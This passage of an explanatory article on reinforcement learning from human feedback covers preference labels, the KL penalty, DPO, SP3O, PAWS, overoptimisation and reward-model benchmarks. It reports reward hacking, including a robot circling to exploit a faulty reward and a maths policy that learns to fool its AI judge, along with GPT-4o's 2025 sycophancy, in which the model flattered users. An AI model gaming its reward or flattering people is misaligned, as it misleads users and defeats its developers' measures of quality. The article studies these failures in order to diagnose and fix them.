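A larger reward model, trained on human feedback, made all the choices in this experiment and was also used to evaluate the final policies. The study therefore shows how quickly a policy can learn one consistent set of preferences. People are less consistent, so the saving could be smaller if they made the choices.

Asghari and colleagues also had to prevent a collapse seen in earlier online methods, where the policy improved for a while and then got sharply worse. In their method, the basic training signal for a response is the predicted probability that it beats another response, minus one half. A response with a 70 per cent chance of winning gets 0.2, and its rival gets −0.2. Adding a small positive constant to both signals stopped the collapse.

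### What the 2017 system achieved

With 700 human labels per task, the 2017 system nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward in all eight simulated robot tasks, although its results varied more from run to run. With 1,400 simulated labels, it did slightly better than reinforcement learning on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this was because the learned reward assigned positive rewards to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward.

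The seven Atari games were harder. Each human-labelled run used 5,500 labels and was compared with the same kind of algorithm trained on the game's own score.

| Game | Result |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | 3,300 simulated labels matched the standard or came close |
| Seaquest | simulated labels eventually came near the standard, but more slowly |
| Q*bert | the same with simulated labels, but human labels failed to get past the first level |
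| Space Invaders, Breakout | substantial improvement with simulated labels, but never up to the standard |
| Enduro | human labels beat the standard |

In Enduro, an agent acting at random almost never overtakes a car, but the labellers gave credit for getting closer to one, which helped the agent reach the point of overtaking for the first time.

In the 2018 experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, labellers seemed to prefer clips in which the agent explored in a promising direction, but some agents got stuck repeating the moves that had earned approval instead of exploring further. Partly for this reason, agents trained on human labels did clearly worse than those trained on simulated labels in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

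Comparisons can't help much if the policy never does anything useful. Without demonstrations, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. Ibarz and colleagues therefore had each policy imitate an expert's recorded games before learning from comparisons. In their experiments, this typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

Christiano and colleagues also trained behaviours for which no reward function existed. Besides the backflip, they taught a simulated two-legged runner to move forward on one leg, using 800 comparisons and less than an hour of labelling. In Enduro, they used about 1,300 comparisons to teach an agent to keep level with other cars instead of passing them. The agent did this for much of each episode but faltered when the background changed. The researchers supplied the labels for all three behaviours themselves and offered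 videos as evidence, so the results show that the method can produce such behaviour but not how reliably.

In each experiment with human labels, people spent between 30 minutes and five hours labelling. An Atari run took about a day on a machine with one graphics processor. The computing cost nearly as much as the labels, so Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of labels further would save little. That conclusion depends on paying labellers the minimum wage, and it would not hold for a chatbot whose labellers are doctors or programmers.

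### Staying close to a reference policy

Training on a reward model can damage a language model's existing ability to write well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy*, usually a copy of the model from before this stage of training. The penalised reward for a response y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy writes y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference policy does. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when the two policies are identical. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

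The robot's two runs can stand in for two responses to the same prompt. Suppose that the reference policy chooses the careful run 20 per cent of the time and the fast one 80 per cent. The best policy multiplies each of these probabilities by exp(r/β), then rescales them to add up to 1:

| β | Probability of the careful run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32% |
| 0.2 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 99% |

With β = 0.2, the penalty on the careful run is 0.2 · ln(0.86/0.20), or 0.29, which reduces its score from 0.48 to about 0.18. The fast run is less likely than under the reference policy, so its penalty is negative and raises its score from −0.17 to about 0.18. Because the penalised scores are equal, shifting probability from one run to the other gains nothing.

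The penalty keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text people compared, where the reward model's scores are most likely to be right. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that the penalty also preserves variety, because a policy that maximised the score alone could give the same high-scoring answer every time. In the 2019 story experiments, labellers judged whether a continuation was cheerful, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic.

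Two runs with the same β can end up at very different distances from the reference policy. So for some experiments, the 2019 researchers chose a target divergence and adjusted β automatically, raising it when the policy was too far from the reference and lowering it when the policy was too close. They trained the policy with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which limits how much each update can gain by changing the probability of an action. PPO became the standard algorithm for this kind of training.

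### How training has changed

According to *PaperGym* (2026), training on automatically checkable answers had become the dominant way to improve reasoning by 2026. The same training loop can include tasks that a program can only partly check, as in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026).

Many of these systems use GRPO, which needs no critic. The policy writes a group of responses, often eight, to the same prompt, and GRPO measures how far each response's score is from the group's average, in standard deviations. If the average is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 0.5, a response that scores 3.0 is 2 standard deviations above average. Any constant that the reward model adds to all its scores for one prompt cancels out, which is useful because comparisons can't determine that constant.

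Papers differ on whether and how to use the divergence penalty. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) uses it with β = 0.1. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* trains with no effective penalty, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) omits it for its main comparisons, though it deducts reward for very long responses. Asghari and colleagues keep a penalty but measure the distance from a running average of the policy's recent versions, so the reference changes during training.

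Leaving out the penalty is easier to justify when the reward comes from a proof checker, which is as reliable on unusual proofs as on ordinary ones. A language model that grades answers against a rubric may well be less accurate on answers unlike those in its training data.

### Direct preference optimisation

The penalised reward also makes it possible to train a policy on preference labels without fitting a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues call their method *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). It starts from the fact that the best policy, π\*, gives every response to a prompt the same penalised reward, as it did for the robot's two runs. If c(x) is that shared value, then

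r(x, y) = β ln[π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + c(x).

The reward for a response is therefore β times the logarithm of how much more likely the best policy is to write it than the reference policy, plus a constant for the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the constant drops out. Putting the policy in training, π, in place of π\* gives a loss for a chosen response y_c and a rejected one y_r:

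loss = −ln σ(β ln[π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] − β ln[π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)]),

where σ is the logistic function. This is the usual reward-model loss, with the policy's own log-probabilities supplying the scores.

In the robot example, with β = 0.2, the best policy makes the careful run 4.3 times as likely as the reference policy does, and the fast run 0.17 times as likely. The natural logarithms of these two ratios differ by 3.21, and multiplying by 0.2 gives 0.64, the difference between the two runs' unrounded rewards.

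Each training step makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The step is larger when the policy's implied rewards rank the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the policy degenerate. They also proved that, under mild assumptions, writing the reward in this form loses no generality, because for any reward function some policy implies the same rewards apart from a constant for each prompt.

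DPO doesn't need a reward model, a reinforcement learning algorithm, or text generation during training. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), this makes the code simpler and training more stable. In the original tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and matched or beat PPO on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

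The derivation of DPO relies on the policy choosing the whole response. A language model chooses every token, but a robot's run also depends on events it doesn't control, such as someone moving a chair. The formula for whole responses therefore doesn't directly apply to whole runs in an unpredictable environment. DPO also compares responses to the same prompt, whereas the robot's segments start in different places.

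### SP3O

*Segment Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (SP3O), which Assmus and colleagues published in August 2026, avoids both restrictions. It has no reward model and no critic. Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy becomes the reference policy and produces complete trajectories.
2. A program cuts these into segments of equal length and pairs them at random, choosing early segments more often because later rewards count for less.
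3. Labellers compare each pair many times, and the share of votes gives an estimate of how much better one segment is.
4. The algorithm updates the policy several times on these estimates before the next round.

The third step inverts the Bradley-Terry formula. If 37 of 50 answers favour segment B over segment A, the estimated difference is ln(37/13), or 1.05. With only one answer, the estimate would be infinite.

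In the fourth step, the policy moves away from the reference policy, which produced the segments. To correct for this, the algorithm multiplies each estimated difference by the ratio of the new policy's probability of the recorded actions to the reference policy's. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely to take each action in a three-action segment, the ratio is 1.1³, or about 1.33. Clipping, as in PPO, limits how much a large ratio can add. A version with a divergence penalty did no better on the robots.

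In all three robot simulations, SP3O beat the three whole-episode methods on the longest episodes with at least one of the segment lengths tested. In the test on reducing toxic text, it clearly beat an online version of DPO at the same divergence from the original model. With short continuations, it did about as well as P3O, the method it extends.

These experiments did not compare SP3O with a method that uses a reward model, and SP3O needs far more labels than such methods do. For the simulated runner, with episodes of 1,000 steps and segments of 20, each update used 2,250 pairs with 50 answers per pair, or about 11 million answers over 100 updates. The 2017 system used 700 labels per robot task. The SP3O paper acknowledges that the method suits only cases where feedback is easy to get, for instance from an AI model or a program.

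### PAWS

PAWS, published in June 2026 by Taranovic and colleagues, needs far fewer labels, but it does train a separate network. This network estimates the advantage of each action, which is the negative of its regret, instead of its reward. PAWS then trains the policy to imitate recorded segments, without running it in the environment. Each segment counts in proportion to

exp(total advantage / λ),

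so the policy mostly copies the better ones. For example, suppose the network gives segments A and B totals of −0.083 and 0.119. With λ = 0.1, the actions in B count 7.5 times as much as those in A. Every action in a segment gets the same weight, which avoids the credit assignment problem.

A small λ makes the policy copy only a few segments, while a large one makes it copy good and bad alike. PAWS sets λ by choosing how many segments should effectively count:

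effective number = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

With weights of 7.5 and 1, the two segments have an effective number of about 1.3. Taranovic and colleagues set the effective number to a tenth of the data for the robot-arm tasks. This worked best with 500 comparisons, but keeping a larger share worked better with 50.

The table gives the average success rate on ten simulated robot-arm tasks. *Contrastive preference learning* (CPL) trains the policy directly on preferences, as DPO does. The Preference Transformer learns a separate scoring network and trains the policy on that network's scores for single steps.

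| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating all segments equally | 46.2% | 57.3% |
| CPL | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1% | 73.5% |
| PAWS | 51.6% | 78.2% |

With 50 comparisons, CPL did worse than ignoring the preferences. A program generated the labels by ranking segments by an expert policy's log-probabilities, which correspond to advantages for this type of policy. Such labels suit methods that assume people judge by regret, such as PAWS and CPL.

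Taranovic and colleagues also ran a small test with real labels, in which ten people each compared 50 pairs for two of the tasks. In opening a door, the best version of PAWS succeeded 86.0 per cent of the time, compared with 76.9 per cent for the Preference Transformer and 55.6 per cent for CPL. In pressing a button, PAWS succeeded 57.2 per cent of the time and the Preference Transformer 55.2 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error.

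### What a separate reward model adds

Leaving out the reward model, as direct preference optimization (DPO) does, saves memory and compute and removes a component that can overfit or give misleading scores. The saving matters most when a good set of labels already exists and the aim is a moderate improvement to a language model. In that case, DPO needs little more than ordinary supervised learning.

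A disadvantage of DPO is that it learns only from pairs that already have labels, whereas a reward model can score any number of new responses after people have stopped labelling. Asghari and colleagues tried several ways to update their policy online without a reward model. The best did somewhat better than offline training but much worse than the version with a reward model. This result comes from a single team and one family of models, but it fits the robot-arm results, where both methods with a separate scoring network beat CPL.

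*AERO* combines the two approaches. It trains its policy with the DPO loss but also keeps an ensemble of reward models, which labels the pairs its members agree on and sends the rest to a more trusted labeller. The policy trains on both kinds of label, while the ensemble trains only on the trusted ones, because learning from its own labels would gradually reinforce its mistakes.

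## Finding out whether the reward model has gone wrong

A robot can get high scores from a faulty reward model without crossing the room. After one step of fitting to the labeller's preference for segment B, the model's weights are 0.119 per metre and −0.440 per bump. The careful crossing covers 4 metres and scores 0.48. Driving 10 metres in circles on a clear patch of floor scores 1.19, so a policy that maximises this reward will circle until time runs out.

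Several faults could make the robot circle, and watching it doesn't show which one is responsible. The labels may have been misleading, or the reward model may fit them badly. The reward model may also fit the labels well but give wrong scores to behaviour that nobody has labelled. If the robot wanders instead of circling, the reward may be sound and the policy may have failed to learn from it. These faults need different repairs and produce different signs.

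| Fault | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading labels | Predicted reward is high and labellers like the clips, but the task isn't done | Have someone judge a sample of pairs with better information, such as a second camera |
| Poor fit to the labels | Many predictions are wrong even for pairs used in fitting | Compare the model's accuracy with how often people agree |
| Failure on new behaviour | Predicted reward rises while behaviour gets worse | Label the current policy's segments and measure accuracy on those |
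| Policy fails to optimise a sound reward | Predicted reward stays low | Use the reward model to score a run known to be good |

Someone can produce a good run by steering the robot carefully across the room by remote control, and the reward model can then score it. If this run scores 0.48 and the policy's own runs score −0.17, the reward model already favours the better behaviour, so the problem lies in the policy's training. If the policy's runs score 1.19 instead, training has worked and the reward model is wrong.

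A reward model's accuracy should be judged against the highest accuracy it could achieve, which is limited because people don't always repeat their own choices. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated theirs only 68 per cent of the time after three days. Someone who picks the same response 80 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion, repeats a choice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If the participants chose this way, even a perfect reward model could predict at most about 80 per cent of their choices, so an accuracy of 70 per cent would be better than it sounds.

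### When more labels help

The robot's labels so far include no circles, but adding some may not correct the reward model. Suppose a labeller prefers three metres towards the far wall to three metres round a circle, with no bumps in either segment. The segments match in distance and bumps, so their partial returns are equal whatever the weights. The model predicts 0.5, the loss is 0.69 and the gradient is zero, so labels like this leave the weights unchanged, however many are collected.

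Metres and bumps don't show whether the robot has reached the wall, so the designer has to add an input, such as how much closer to the wall each step brings the robot. A neural network that receives camera images may already have the information it needs. But if people consistently prefer one kind of clip and the loss on those pairs doesn't fall, it makes sense to examine the inputs before paying for more labels.

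More labels would fix a different fault, the negative weight on metres after two steps of fitting to the preference for B. Adding the label that ranks a clean three-metre drive above standing still gave weights of 0.53 and −2.28. These raise the careful crossing's score from −1.32 to 2.12, but they also raise the circles' score to 5.3.

### Labels that mislead

Misleading labels are hard to detect from inside the training process. In OpenAI's 2017 work, for example, a robot hand appeared to grasp an object but did not. A reward model could still fit the evaluators' labels well, and a policy could still earn a high score from it. More labels from the same camera angle would only have reinforced the error.

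The white lines that OpenAI added to the scene solved the problem by changing what the evaluators saw. In a simulator, a program could also check directly whether the fingers touched the object.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), training combined several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

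The added signal came from ratings of single replies rather than comparisons, so a thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user would have preferred a franker reply. Comparisons can reward flattery too, since people may choose the more agreeable of two replies. OpenAI's account also doesn't establish that the ratings alone caused the change. The update also altered how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment.

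OpenAI's checks before launch missed the model's sycophancy. Its standard tests generally gave good results, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. But the trial was poorly suited to finding a fault in the thumbs ratings used in the reward, because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, and later said this was "the wrong call".

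The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since said it will test for sycophancy before launches and treat concerns about a model's behaviour as grounds to block a launch, even when its metrics look good.

### How overoptimisation develops

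Training the policy can also cause the reward model to fail, because as the policy's score improves, its behaviour moves away from what people labelled and towards whatever the reward model overrates. *Overoptimisation* is the stage at which the score keeps rising but real quality falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. As they optimised a policy against one of the smaller models, that model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

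They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy writes n responses and a program keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gold score's gain followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d).

Here α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and returns to zero when d = 5. The divergence for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at about 1,400 responses. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and the formula then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

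Larger reward models and more labels both gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many labels helped, but going over the same labels four times didn't. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

The penalty for moving away from the reference policy acted like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at a given divergence from that policy, although the researchers warn that this result could depend on their settings. Overoptimisation also occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also describes methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

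### How much further more labels allow a policy to go

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K).

The reasoning treats each response's true quality as an independent draw from a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about any others, so the most the labels can do is help a policy find the best of those 2M. The best draw improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If all the labelled responses could answer the same prompt, the limit is 3.9 standard deviations above average with 1,000 comparisons and 5.4 with a million.

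Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For the smallest model with error-free labels, √ln M, where M is the number of labels, explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak quality under best-of-n. Plain ln M explained 99.0 per cent, and a straight line in M explained 57.1 per cent. The data don't clearly establish the exact formula for this model, but they show that the returns from extra labels diminish quickly.

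The rule also suggests that a policy's permitted divergence should grow with ln M, so doubling the number of labels justifies an increase of only about 0.7. Aouad and colleagues tested selecting and reweighting responses from a fixed policy. They left tests with human preferences and policy training to later work.

A developer who relies on human labels has no gold score to plot, but can instead save the policy at intervals and have people compare its latest runs with those of the previous version. If people start to prefer the older runs while the predicted reward is still rising, training has probably gone too far.

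### Remedies since 2025

The most direct remedy is to collect new labels on the policy's latest behaviour and fit the reward model again. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated the whole cycle four times with a small language model, using a larger reward model as the labeller. Overoptimisation tended to decrease with each round, but for most versions of the method the gains shrank after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

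Fitting each new reward model to the labels from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest labels or a fixed-size sample. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was safest, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. However, restarting discards what the policy has learned.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead change how the policy trains. They start from the idea that exploitable errors often form narrow peaks in the reward. If two almost identical answers get very different scores, at least one score must be wrong, provided that true quality changes gradually. Their method maximises

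average predicted reward − γ · (size of the gradient)²,

where the gradient shows how fast the average reward changes as training adjusts the policy's internal numbers, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. This steers the policy towards flatter regions, where small changes have little effect on the reward. Calculating the penalty exactly would be expensive, so the program estimates it from the gradients at two nearby settings of the policy.

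One test trained a policy with half a billion parameters to solve school maths problems, using a slightly larger model to judge its answers. In ordinary training, the policy learned to fool the judge and its true accuracy collapsed. The gradient penalty prevented this. Across the experiments, it also worked better than the usual divergence penalty, including with reward models learned from comparisons.

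Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't rule out regions that are flat but wrong. The robot's circles are probably in such a region, since a slightly wider circle gets almost the same score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of remedies, points out that optimising less doesn't repair an unreliable reward. A robot under a strong divergence penalty might circle less often, but its reward model would still score circles higher than a careful crossing.

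### Why held-out accuracy is not enough

Accuracy on held-out comparisons shows whether a reward model has merely memorised its training labels. But the held-out pairs normally come from the same policies as the training pairs, so they contain little of the behaviour that later training will produce.

A reward model can have a very low error rate and still have a serious fault. Suppose one clip in 1,000 shows the robot circling, so about 0.2 per cent of random pairs include a circling clip. A reward model that ranks all of those pairs wrongly and every other pair correctly is about 99.8 per cent accurate. Yet if circling gets the highest score, a policy trained on that model will circle all the time.

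In a 2023 result cited by Aouad and colleagues, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao showed that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward model can fail even when labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model. Training on a more cautious estimate, which lowers the reward where the labels give little evidence, succeeds if the labels cover enough of the relevant behaviour.

Average accuracy also doesn't show where the mistakes are. Wolf and colleagues note earlier evidence that reward models are poorly calibrated for high-scoring responses, which training will make more common. It therefore helps to calculate accuracy separately for the pairs with the highest predicted rewards.

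### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still work poorly for training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to low *reward variance*, which means the scores differ little among the responses that the current policy is likely to produce. Policy gradient algorithms learn from these differences, so they make little progress when the variance is low. Measuring accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores.

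Suppose two reward models score three runs:

| Run | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful crossing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fast crossing with bumps | 0.49 | −0.50 |
| Fall down the stairs | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Both models rank the runs correctly. If the policy produces careful and fast crossings equally often and never falls, the reward variance is 0.000025 under Model 1 and 0.25 under Model 2. Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. The variance is 10,000 times smaller under Model 1, so this lower limit on training time is about 22 times higher.

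Model 1 would work well for a policy that often falls down the stairs, because it clearly separates falls from crossings. So the best reward model depends on the policy. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that a learned reward with higher variance could produce better policies than the true reward.

A developer whose policy has stopped improving should check the spread of predicted rewards over its current responses before blaming the reinforcement learning algorithm. Multiplying every score by ten won't fix a narrow spread if the algorithm rescales rewards. High variance isn't enough either, because a reward model with confident but wrong scores would quickly teach the policy the wrong behaviour.

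### Training a fresh policy on the finished reward model

A reward model may work only for the policy that trained alongside it. Ibarz and colleagues found this in some Atari games when they trained new agents from scratch on finished reward models. Such retraining can expose errors that the original policy never encountered.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied what makes reward models fail such tests. They ran reward learning on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, with different amounts of total training for the original policy but the same number of labels. They did ten runs at each setting and trained five new policies on each finished reward model. With more training, the original policy scored higher on the true reward, but the new policies scored lower.

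The labels may explain why. After 8 million steps of training, most of the labelled segments showed good running, whereas after 1 million they covered bad, middling and good running more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suspect that a reward model fitted mainly to good running gives poor guidance to a new policy that can't run yet. A robot that crosses the room well from an early stage would leave a similar gap in the labels, because people would see few clips of it getting stuck behind a chair.

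In a second experiment, an agent earned reward for staying in one of two connected rooms. The original policy rarely visited the other room, so the labels barely constrained the rewards there, and a single neural network sometimes gave parts of it very high scores. Some new policies then earned almost no true reward, far less than the original, while others did better than the original. Averaging five networks lowered these mistaken scores, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original. The original policy performed about the same with one network or five, so its results did not reveal the problem.

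These were simple tasks with simulated labels, and varying the original policy's training did not have the same clear effect in the two-room type of environment. If the reward model fails the retraining test, a developer who needs only the existing policy can keep it and discard the reward model, but the reward model must pass if the developer wants to reuse it with a better algorithm or a different robot.

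### What benchmark scores predict

Developers of language models can compare reward models on public benchmarks before training a policy. However, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unreleased questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to score a correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25 per cent. Five categories cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. The sixth, *ties*, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly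 favouring one right answer over another. The final score is the average of the six category scores.

Malik and colleagues first tested whether a reward model's RewardBench 2 score predicts how well it chooses the best of 16 responses. Across 113 models and seven standard tests, the correlation between the score and the quality of the choices was 0.87, so the benchmark is a good guide for this use.

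The benchmark score was a much weaker guide to how well a reward model would work in training. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with 17 reward models. Low scores gave some warning of poor results, but suitable reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when the reward model had learned from different prompts, so some of the highest-scoring reward models gave little or no improvement. They advise applying a good reward model's training recipe to a model related to the policy, instead of downloading the highest-scoring reward model.

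The top score has risen only slightly since then. In 2025 the leader was Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter model that outputs a single number, with a score of 84.1. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reached 85.0 with a 27-billion-parameter language model that chooses rubrics and runs checks before giving its verdict. With reference material for individual examples, it reached 86.0. The same language model scored 81.1 without this procedure.

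IF-RewardBench, a newer test of instruction-following, separates the two leaders far more clearly. It measures how closely a model's ranking of responses matches the correct one, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Skill-RM scored 0.524 and Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 0.133. But better ranking again brought only a small gain in training. A policy trained with Skill-RM averaged 45.9 on three instruction-following tests, compared with 44.7 for the most similar earlier method.
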